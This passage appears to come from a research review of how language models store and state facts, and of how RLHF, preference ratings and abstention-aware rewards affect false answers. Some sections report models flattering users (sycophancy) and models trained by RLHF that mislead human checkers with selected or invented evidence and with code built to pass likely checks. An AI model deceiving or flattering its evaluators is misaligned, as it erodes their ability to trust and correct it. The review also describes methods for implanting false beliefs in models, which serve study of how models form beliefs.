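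Calderon and colleagues looked for hidden facts in much larger models using only the models' outputs. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted each as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the passage leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two in each direction (where Oasis first played, and who first played at the Boardwalk). GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts when they answered directly. When they reasoned first, this fell to 11–12%.

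Rarity affected recall more than storage. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-read pages and 99.5% from the most-read. Of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 63.3% from the least-read pages and 84.6% from the most-read. This qualifies premise 1, but only for the kind of fact that Wikipedia contains. Developers are likely to give Wikipedia priority in pretraining, and many of its facts also appear elsewhere, so the result is weak evidence about a birthday mentioned in a single obituary. Smaller models encoded fewer of the facts. Gemma3 with 27 billion weights failed to encode 23% of them, and the version with 1 billion failed to encode 85%.

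### How far a reward for correct answers reaches

Rewarding correct answers might help a model recall facts that are already in its weights. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 to 8 billion weights to answer short factual questions without reasoning first. The reward depended only on whether another model judged the answer correct, not on human preferences. They removed every test question about a fact that appeared in the training questions, so the models couldn't improve by memorizing answers.

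Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, from 30.2% to 46.4% for Llama, from 22.8% to 36.9% for OLMo and from 21.4% to 34.1% for Qwen. The average relative gain over four test sets was about 27%. Direct preference optimization added at most 1.5 points on Natural Questions, even with pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. It learns from a fixed collection of pairs, whereas reinforcement learning keeps sampling new answers from the model as the model changes.

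To find out where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question before training. Of the questions the model first got wrong, training fixed about 52% of those with 9 to 16 correct samples, but only 6–13% of those with none. Given 256 attempts, the untrained model could usually find the facts that the trained model gave straight away. Yang and colleagues conclude that the reward made answers the model already had more likely and did not add facts. Some of the correct answers that had never appeared in the samples could also be better guesses, since a name or date in a question often narrows the possibilities.

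The models showed no meaningful improvement on the fourth test set, SimpleQA. They started at 4–5%, and right answers came up too rarely for the reward to strengthen them.

Reasoning can be trained in a similar way. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to reason about mathematics and code don't reason well by default when recalling facts, and that rewarding correct answers can improve this reasoning.

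These results support premise 2 as stated, but make it less useful to the case for a belief store. If a large model has encoded nearly every fact that users ask about, a developer mostly needs to change how the model uses those facts. The premise sets a real limit only where the fact is missing, as many of the SimpleQA answers may have been from these small models.

### How stable a model's beliefs are

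A model barely believes a fact if it states it in one context but not in another. Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues asked 24 models 13,000 questions about beliefs and facts in a *Nature Machine Intelligence* study, summarized in Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). The newer models (GPT-4o and those released after it) correctly judged 91.1% of true statements and 91.5% of false ones, compared with 84.8% and 71.5% for older models.

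The models did worse when a user stated a belief and then asked, "Do I believe this?" Newer models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely. They tended to correct the user instead. When the belief belonged to someone else ("Mary believes that…"), the drop was only 1.6% for newer models and 15.5% for older ones.

This is weaker evidence against stable beliefs than it may seem, because the questions were about the user's beliefs, not the model's. A model that insists on correcting the user could even be holding to its own view too firmly. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, has more direct evidence. Models judged true statements correctly 85.7% of the time when the statement stood alone and 92.1% when the speaker introduced it with "I know". Their judgment of the same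 fact therefore depended partly on the wording, though a speaker who claims to know something does give a listener some reason to accept it.

The two-way questions that Calderon and colleagues asked are a better test of a model's own beliefs. Anyone who believes Oasis first played at the Boardwalk also believes that the band that first played there was Oasis. Yet GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. The reverse questions were no harder when the models could pick the answer from a list, and reasoning before answering reduced GPT-5's gap from 9 points to 2. The model had therefore usually encoded the link between the two names, but whether it could use that link depended on how someone asked.

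### Writing new facts into the weights

Developers can also try to change the stored facts directly. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of making a model accept a false claim, for example, that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The simplest is to state the claim in the prompt. Mechanistic editing changes a small set of weights that seem to store the fact. Synthetic-document fine-tuning trains the model on many generated texts that treat the claim as true.

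Each method was judged by belief depth, the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining. The test has three parts. The first is whether the model uses the claim in indirectly related tasks. For example, a model that really accepts the higher baking temperature should allow for more wear on the ovens when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. The second is whether the claim survives when the model criticizes it or debates an opponent. The third is whether the model's internal calculations represent the claim in the same way as true claims.

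Mechanistic editing largely failed the first part. Prompting passed it, but the models often dropped the claim when challenged. Training on synthetic documents worked best, and a Qwen model trained this way still gave 450°F after nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning. But claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, remained fragile. A probe trained on a mixture of implanted truths and falsehoods could also pick out most of the false claims, except for some plausible events dated around the end of the model's training data.

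*Believe It or Not* reports that fine-tuning worked well when the documents consistently repeated the claim and stated it directly, while the apparent credibility of the source made little difference. The method can therefore plant a mistake as easily as correct one, and the weights don't record why the model accepts the claim. It also takes a lot of text. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000 generated documents for models that each learned a single claim. It also tried a less demanding method, training a model to accept whatever claims appear in a special part of its prompt. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the models still abandoned the claims when users challenged them over several turns.

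Niwa and colleagues instead tried to weaken false beliefs. They asked a model to fill in the statement that would lead to its wrong answer, then trained it to make that statement less probable and the corresponding true one more probable. Accuracy on new questions rose by up to 9.6 points in models of about 7 billion weights. The statement a model gives to explain an answer may not be what produced the answer, but the improvement on new questions suggests that the method does more than correct individual mistakes.

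### Making room for rare truths

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) challenge premise 2 most directly in *PretrainRL*, where they argue that common facts crowd out rare ones. If the training text says 1,000 times more often that brand A's shoes are red than that brand B's are blue, a model may learn to follow "shoes are" with "red" whatever the brand. For brand B, "blue" then has a low probability and "red" a high one. Their method first lowers the probability of the falsehood so that the truth's can rise.

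They find the likely falsehoods by asking the model many questions of one type and listing the 20 answers it gives most often. Each training example pairs the right answer, *w*, with a wrong one from this list, *l*. The first part of the loss is the formula used in direct preference optimization:

−log σ(β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)])

Here π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability before this training, β is a constant that controls the strength of the effect, and σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^−x). This loss can fall even if both answers become less probable, as long as the wrong one drops further. Liu and colleagues therefore add the ordinary next-word loss on the right answer. They apply the method as a continuation of pretraining.

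The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of mostly rare facts, with each part of the loss alone and with both.

| Model and test | Before | Preference loss only | Next-word loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, PopQA | 13.1 | 9.7 | 30.0 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 16.3 | 13.1 | 38.5 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, Wikidata | 20.7 | 33.8 | 37.4 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, Wikidata | 24.0 | 38.5 | 31.5 | 47.6 |

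The combination did best every time, so making falsehoods less likely seems to help. On PopQA, however, the preference loss alone made the models less accurate. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, the 4B model's score fell from 71.8% to 66.1%, though ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data reduced it to 4.0%.

Liu and colleagues say the method belongs in pretraining because later stages make a model's knowledge more rigid, but their results show only a small difference. On PopQA, the 4B model gained 24.6 points when they started from the pretrained version and 22.5 when they started from one that had already been through later training.

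How to interpret the gains depends on whether the models were trained on the tested facts. The main text describes training on the PopQA questions three times and then testing on PopQA, and does not mention holding out any questions. If the models saw the tested facts in training, the results show that developers can write a list of known facts into the weights, but not that this makes a model more accurate about other facts.

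*PretrainRL* therefore narrows premise 2 without refuting it. Together with synthetic documents, it rules out the strong version, that training after the main pretraining run can't change what a model knows. But in both cases developers supplied the new content as text or answers, and next-word training on that material produced much of the change. A reward that only scores the model's own answers doesn't supply new content. To add a missing fact to the weights, someone must first have a record of the right answer, even if the finished model no longer uses that record.

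## What human preference ratings reward

Premise 3 is that human preference is a poor signal of truth. This matters most for facts that a model has in its weights but doesn't reliably state, because a reward can train the model to state them reliably only if the scorer can identify the right answer. In RLHF, that depends on what the reward model has learned from people's choices.

### What a comparison records

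To train a reward model, developers need pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that a person preferred, *w*, and one that the person rejected, *l*. If r(w) and r(l) are the model's scores for the two answers, the loss for the pair is

−log σ(r(w) − r(l))

where σ(x) is again 1/(1 + e^−x). The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by two points, and 2.13 when it trails by two. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this loss to build InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Their raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs.

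The loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it, and a score of zero has no meaning of its own. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point after training, by shifting the scores until the human-written demonstration answers averaged zero. A negative score therefore doesn't mean that an answer is false or that giving no answer would have been better.

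The size of a gap between scores measures how consistently people prefer one answer, not how much better that answer is. Suppose 88% of raters prefer "I don't know" to a wrong cinema time, and 88% prefer it to a wrong dose of a medicine. Both wrong answers should then score two points below "I don't know", because the raters had no way to report that the wrong time would waste an evening while the wrong dose could kill.

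In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, Schulman said that a reward model based on rankings predicts which of two answers is better but gives no effective signal of how much better, more informative or more correct it is. He added that long answers are rarely entirely wrong and more often mix true and false information. An extreme case is one mistake in 100 lines of code. A rater who compares two such answers gives one overall judgment of everything in them.

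### A date that the rater cannot check

Suppose a user asks when a small railway bridge opened, and raters see three replies: a confident false date, a confident true date, and "I don't know". With no source to check the dates against, the raters choose each date over the other half the time, so the two dates get the same score. Whether that score is higher than the score for "I don't know" depends on what the raters think of that reply, or on how their instructions tell them to judge it.

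In the table, "I don't know" always scores zero, and the other scores are invented. A two-point lead again means 88% of raters prefer the higher-scoring reply.

| Raters | True date | False date | When a guess pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't check, and like to get an answer | 2 | 2 | Always |
| Can't check, and reward caution | −2 | −2 | Never |
| Can check | 2 | −2 | When the chance of being right is above 50% |

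The last column follows from the expected score. If *p* is the chance that the model's date is right, guessing pays when

p × r(true) + (1 − p) × r(false) > r(silence).

With the first set of raters, a guess with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right still gets a higher reward than no answer. With the second, the model gets the highest reward by withholding all dates, even those it could state correctly. Only the raters who can check the answers reward the model for distinguishing the dates it can state correctly from those it can't.

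Even their ratings set the confidence threshold for answering at a level nobody chose. For a question about a medicine, a developer might want the model to answer only when it is at least 90% sure. If a right answer scores 2 and silence scores 0, a wrong answer must score −18. The raters' choices would produce that score only if about one rater in 66 million preferred the wrong answer to silence. The same threshold would result if raters hardly preferred a right answer to silence, but then the reward would barely encourage answering. A developer who wants a particular penalty for errors has to set it directly with a scoring rule instead of inferring it from comparisons.

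The penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model weakens these effects without changing their direction. At the optimum, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the fine-tuned model gave the true date 20% of the time, false dates 30% of the time, and no date 50% of the time. With the first set of raters and β equal to 1, the shares become 35%, 53% and 12%. The model now gives both true and false dates more often, but when it gives a date, it is still right 40% of the time.

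### Hilton's reasons

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Jacob Hilton listed reasons why it is harder to train a model not to make things up than to remove other faults. Some of the difficulty comes from pretraining and from supervised examples that contain facts the model lacks. Reinforcement learning could in theory correct this by rewarding well-calibrated uncertainty, but the signal is noisy, so it takes far more examples than teaching a simple rule of behaviour. Even a perfectly calibrated model that answers only when it is 95% sure will sometimes be wrong.

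Hilton's remaining reason was that raters make mistakes about what is correct, especially on complex topics. He suspected that these mistakes caused only a minority of models' fabrications at the time, but he considered them the most pernicious cause. More reinforcement learning doesn't remove these mistakes, and they directly reward a model for deceiving people.

Collecting more comparisons helps when raters' mistakes are random, but not when raters tend to prefer a falsehood. If raters choose the true answer 60% of the time, with random slips, more comparisons make the reward model more likely to score the true answer higher. If they choose it only 40% of the time because the falsehood sounds more convincing, more comparisons make the reward model more likely to score the falsehood higher. Disagreement among raters is therefore not a serious problem in itself. The raters who trained InstructGPT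 agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and their combined ratings could still favor the right answers. For this reason, Hilton urged laboratories to put the quality of ratings ahead of their quantity.

### InstructGPT, GPT-4 and popular myths

OpenAI's early results are still informative because the company described what its raters did. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers to about 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts, and then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 more. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

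However, a chart in the paper shows that the version with supervised fine-tuning alone made up less information than the versions with RLHF. The improvement therefore came from the demonstrations, and RLHF reversed part of it, even though raters preferred the RLHF models' answers overall. These figures measure unfaithfulness to a document, not factual error, so they are only indirect evidence about false statements.

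The decline may be due to the raters' instructions rather than their ignorance. When they produced the training data, OpenAI asked them to put helpfulness above truthfulness. In the final evaluation, it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The reward model therefore learned from ratings that gave truthfulness less weight than OpenAI itself gave it.

OpenAI also told the raters to reward humility, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this made InstructGPT hedge too much. When the model was asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that nobody could predict this accurately. This hedging resembles the second row of the table, in which the model loses credit for answers it could have given.

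RLHF looks better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The InstructGPT paper says in its introduction that its models gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. However, its results section calls the gains "small but significant", and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. OpenAI's 2023 launch announcement, *GPT-4*, provides clearer evidence because it compares one model before and after RLHF. The pretrained GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but after RLHF the lead was large.

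RLHF did not add comparable knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions with and without RLHF. This fits premise 2, since RLHF changed which answers GPT-4 gave to tempting questions but not how much it knew for an exam. The report also found that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal factuality tests, but the two models also differ in pretraining, so the gap is weak evidence of what RLHF does.

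Meta's Llama 2 shows a similar gain. In *Truth Forest*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that the pretrained version with 7 billion weights gave true answers to 40.8% of TruthfulQA questions and the chat version to 63.0%. The share of answers both true and informative rose from 37.5% to 58.6%, so the chat version wasn't simply refusing to answer. But Meta used supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF, and the supervised training may account for much of the gain. Vicuna's developers made it from the first LLaMA by supervised training on ChatGPT conversations, and it scored 59.1%, against 30.6% for its base model. Vicuna may have picked up some of the effect of ChatGPT's RLHF from those conversations.

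Chen and colleagues then raised the chat version of Llama 2 to 84.9% without retraining it, by shifting its internal activations in directions that probes associate with truth. Evidently, RLHF had left much of the model's ability to distinguish true from false unused. They argue that a reward model can mistakenly reward unverifiable answers or favor versatility over truth.

Human raters can easily catch popular myths. Many people know, or can quickly check, that the saying "you can't teach an old dog new tricks" is false, and a rater who recognizes the myth will mark down an answer that repeats it. OpenAI reports that on the TruthfulQA benchmark, GPT-4 resisted this saying after RLHF but could still miss subtler details, such as that Elvis Presley's father was not an actor. This success with myths therefore doesn't carry over to errors that raters are less likely to recognize, such as the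 one about the bridge.

### Confidence after preference tuning

Preference tuning can also make a model's confidence a less reliable guide to whether it is wrong. On part of a standard multiple-choice test, OpenAI found that the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.7 percentage points after pretraining to 7.4 points after the later training.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested newer models on questions with open-ended answers. They asked each question 50 times and grouped the replies by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated in this sense if, for example, its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where that share is 70%.

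More than 650 tests covered models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with a billion weights or fewer. Many of the tuned versions were miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of one Mistral model. The pretrained version and the one with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the third, which had both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that direct preference optimization produces the worst calibration of the methods it compares.

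Nakkiran and colleagues explain the good calibration of pretrained models much as Kalai and colleagues do: an overconfident model could lower its next-word loss by making its most likely answer a little less probable. Training tends to find such easy improvements if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. A model that reasons step by step often can't predict its answer until it has worked through the problem. Pretrained models that reasoned this way about mathematics were indeed badly calibrated. They were underconfident, because their most common answer was nearly always right but made up only a small share of the 50 replies.

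The loss used in preference tuning doesn't reward calibrated probabilities. Suppose a pretrained model names one inventor in 60% of its replies and another in 40%, and these are also the chances that each is correct. It answers correctly 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If training then rewards every correct answer, the model gets the most reward by always naming the first inventor. It is then right 60% of the time, but its measured confidence is 100% because its replies never vary. Errors fall from 48% to 40%, while calibration gets much worse. This would happen even with perfect raters, and the drop in calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues report is not in itself evidence of more false answers. But the user loses a warning, because asking the question again no longer produces different answers.

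Hilton guessed that about a hundred times more RLHF would be plenty for calibrated uncertainty, which would mean about two million comparisons if WebGPT's 20,000 are the baseline. Nakkiran and colleagues did not test this guess, because they did not vary the amount of RLHF and they measured how much a model's answers vary, not the doubt it expresses in words. But tuned models were still often overconfident three years after Hilton's guess, which counts against the hope that developers would get well-calibrated models simply by doing more ordinary preference tuning.

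His condition that developers be careful about what they reward now looks more important than the factor of a hundred. The SimpleQA results for o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini suggest that a developer can change how often a model declines to answer without changing its accuracy much, although they don't show what OpenAI did differently.

Hilton's view that rater error was a minor cause may also be out of date. Schulman said in 2023 that raters were finding it hard to keep up with the models. As models stop making the mistakes that people notice, people will miss a larger share of the mistakes that remain.

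### Agreeing with users and persuading raters

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Unlike in the bridge case, the rater here wrongly believes she knows the answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five AI assistants. In existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one, though not usually. Optimizing answers against a reward model sometimes made them less truthful and more sycophantic.

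In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The episode supports premise 3 for casual approval, but it also suggests that a more careful reward can limit sycophancy.

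In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to check either answers to questions about long passages or computer programs. RLHF made the models better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The rate of accepting wrong answers as right rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs. The trained models selected or invented supporting evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read or that passed the checks a person was likely to run.

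A rater's error rate therefore changes as the model is trained. If a developer measures it on a model's answers before RLHF, the figure will be too low afterwards. Mistakes that persuade raters get the same reward as correct answers, so training makes them more common, even if nobody intends it. The models in these experiments were small, and raters at a commercial laboratory may have more time and better tools, so the size of the effect in current chatbots is uncertain.

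### Bad ratings or reinforcement learning

Schulman (2023), in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, describes RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get. Raters' judgements approximate the truth, the reward model approximates those judgements, and the trained language model only approximately maximises the reward model's score.

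If every rater knew the truth and ranked answers by it, the two bridge dates would no longer get equal scores, and agreeing with a mistaken user would no longer be rewarded, so both faults come from the ratings. The overconfidence in the example of the two inventors would remain, because it comes from maximizing a reward.

Even if every human rating were right, a reward model trained on those ratings would still make errors. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into groups and trained reward models on some groups to predict the choices of another. These models predicted 69.6% of the new group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the raters they had learned from. The raters themselves agreed on only about 73% of comparisons, so the reward models copied them fairly well on answers of that kind. But reinforcement learning favors answers that score highly, including unusual ones that the reward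 model overrates. Lambert, who teaches a course on RLHF, says that as training pushes the score up, the quality developers care about usually improves at first and then gets worse. Developers therefore penalize drift from the fine-tuned model.

Yang and colleagues raised factual accuracy with reinforcement learning by rewarding correct answers, so the method itself does not prevent accuracy. When RLHF leaves recoverable factual errors in place, the most likely cause is therefore the human ratings.

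The simplest way to improve ratings is to tell raters to put truth first, which OpenAI did for InstructGPT's final evaluation but not for its training data. Giving raters more time would help them catch errors that a few minutes of checking misses. Having a second person rate each comparison would catch random slips, though not mistakes that both people share. Most InstructGPT comparisons in 2022 had only one rater each, so there was room to add another.

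Raters can also use sources. WebGPT had to collect references for its answers, partly so that people could judge its accuracy more easily. A reference shows only that someone made the claim, so the rater must still decide whether to trust the source. By 2023 OpenAI was also using GPT-4 to help people evaluate AI output, and Schulman expected such help to become necessary. But an assistant with the same gaps in knowledge as the model may approve the model's false date, unless it can look the date up.

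A rater who has the bridge's opening notice can mark down the false date even if it is stated confidently. Premise 3 is therefore strongest for claims that raters lack the means or time to check, and for claims where they share the user's mistake. It is weak for popular myths, where RLHF has a good record.

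## Rewarding a model for saying it does not know

A developer who has an answer key can set the penalty for an error directly instead of leaving it to raters' comparisons. According to premise 4, even such rewards only replace errors with "I don't know." This claim is easiest to test on short questions with one right answer.

### When a guess pays

Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −L. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

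p − L(1 − p).

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when

p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. A penalty of 3 gives a threshold of 3/4, or 75%. A model that is 60% sure should abstain, because answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6.

| Penalty for an error (L) | Threshold (t) | Expected score for answering at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
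| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |
| 19 | 95% | −7.0 |

A developer can get the same effect without negative scores by giving 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because the incentive is easier to see. If an abstention scores 0.75, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the version with negative scores.

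No single confidence threshold for answering suits every question, because some errors do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up meaning for an acronym, which does little harm, with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator.

### Tests that ignore errors

A test that counts only accuracy sets L at zero, which makes the threshold zero too. Any guess with some chance of being right then has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the model believes about the answer. Every question has some answer the test would mark as right, so at least one possible answer has a chance above zero of earning credit, while "I don't know" earns none.

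OpenAI gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday and guesses September 10, which has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Over 1,000 unknown birthdays, such guesses would produce about 3 right answers and 997 wrong ones. This raises accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, and the 997 errors don't lower the score. If each error lost one point, the same guesses would score about −994.

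How tests score "I don't know" matters even if developers never train on them, because developers use test scores to choose between models and training methods. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential evaluations and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench's instructions assign 5 or 6 points out of 10 to a fair answer with problems such as hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help the user, so "I don't know" may score lower than an answer containing a falsehood.

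A small penalty for wrong answers reverses the ranking of the two OpenAI models compared earlier. If each wrong answer loses L points, then per 100 questions o4-mini scores 24 − 75L and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26L. The older model, o4-mini, is more accurate, but gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher when L is above about 0.04.

Kalai and colleagues ran a similar comparison. On the plain questions, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, against 20.6% and 76.8% for the older o4-mini. They then told both models to make their best guess because only right answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. This shows that o4-mini had scored higher on the plain questions because it guessed more often.

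Under the new instructions, GPT-5-mini gave about 6 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones per 100 questions. The guesses it had been withholding were therefore right only about 9% of the time, compared with 43% for the answers it gave on the plain questions. It had been abstaining on the questions it was most likely to get wrong, as it must for abstention to be useful.

### Stating the penalty in the question

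Kalai and colleagues propose open-rubric evaluations, in which the question includes the scoring rule. In a closed-rubric test, the model sees only the question. A model that does well under several stated penalties for wrong answers can guess when guessing is harmless and decline to answer when it isn't.

They tested the idea in February 2026 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple way to reduce errors. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. The user gets the first answer if they do and "I don't know" otherwise. GPT-5's average scores per question were as follows.

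| Scoring | Single answer | With the consistency check |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, unstated | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Penalty of 1, unstated | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| No penalty, stated | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Penalty of 1, stated | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The first two rows score the same answers in two ways, so the difference between them is the error rate. The check cut GPT-5's errors from about 44% to 14% and its correct answers from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the check improved the score of all four models.

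In the third row, errors carry no penalty, so abstaining has no benefit. Kalai and colleagues therefore replaced the check with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers, so the small gain from 0.50 to 0.51 does not come from abstention.

Without any check, stating a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18, so the model can adjust its behaviour to the stakes, but it doesn't adjust enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check and would have done better by answering nothing. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although the stated penalty made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%.

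The consistency check misses any wrong answer that the model repeats. Preference tuning can make a model's replies more uniform without making them more accurate, as in the earlier example of the two inventors, and the check would then catch fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A chatbot has to infer the stakes from the question, and an open-rubric test doesn't measure how well it does that.

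### When training rewards only right answers

Developers can also include penalties for wrong answers in the training reward. Many instead train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, which, like scoring by accuracy, gives a model no reason to say it does not know rather than guess. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured the effect on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. They trained the models on competition mathematics and then gave them problems with no answer, for instance because a necessary number was missing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of the problems in one such set before training and 8% afterwards.

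To fix this, the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for saying "I don't know" on those. The model then declined to answer 85% of the time on the same test set. It also became somewhat less accurate on ordinary mathematics, falling from 90% to 85% on grade-school problems. The largest drop for any model on any test was 10 points. The smallest model barely learned to decline until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training.

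The training also generalized to unanswerable factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of them, up from 9%. But nobody can answer these questions, such as where all aliens are located, and recognizing that is different from a model recognizing that it lacks a fact other people know. The reward does nothing to teach a model to recognize gaps in its own knowledge, because declining an answerable question scores zero, the same as getting it wrong. The accuracy tests also covered only math, so they don't rule out that the model had started to decline factual questions it could have answered.

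### Training with a penalty for errors

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies a penalty for errors to facts that a model may or may not know. The reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above 50%.

The training algorithm samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. A right answer scores +1, an abstention 0 and an error −1. If a group contains only errors and abstentions, the abstentions score above average, so the model learns to abstain. If abstentions also scored −1, every answer in that group would have the same reward and the model would learn nothing from it. Once right answers outnumber errors, the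 average rises above zero and abstentions score below it.

Wei and colleagues trained two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows the average percentages of right and wrong answers when the models had no retrieved documents. The models abstained on the remaining questions.

| Training | Llama, right | Llama, wrong | Qwen, right | Qwen, wrong |
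|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 22.7 | 61.4 |
| RLHF | 20.7 | 57.8 | 21.8 | 62.5 |
| Right 1, anything else −1 | 36.7 | 63.3 | 28.6 | 70.6 |
| Supervised examples of "I don't know" | 19.9 | 33.5 | 9.8 | 11.3 |
| Right 1, abstain 0, wrong −1 | 31.0 | 20.5 | 18.6 | 12.9 |

With the three-level reward, Llama's errors fell by more than half, and it lost only about one right answer per 100 questions. When it answered, it was right 60% of the time, up from 38%. Qwen's rate rose from 27% to 59%, but it lost about 4 right answers per 100 questions. Rewarding only right answers raised accuracy in both models, but errors also rose because the models almost stopped abstaining.

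The RLHF row only modestly supports the claim that preference tuning alone can't remove factual errors. Wei and colleagues trained these versions themselves as a baseline for their own method, and a company with better ratings might get better results. RLHF reduced Llama's errors on CRAG from 44.5% to 35.3% but increased them on the other three sets.

The row for supervised examples shows a different danger, that training a model to abstain can suppress many right answers. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was right, taught the model to reply "I don't know". This reduced errors, but on a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the version of Llama trained this way abstained 91% of the time and got only 2.4% right, compared with 83% for the original model. The three-level reward did not reduce mathematical accuracy, which was 84.6%.

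A developer can move the threshold by changing the reward for abstaining. If that reward is *r* instead of 0, answering has the higher expected reward when p − (1 − p) > r, or p > (1 + r)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of *r* with Llama on CRAG, this time supplying retrieved documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
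| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

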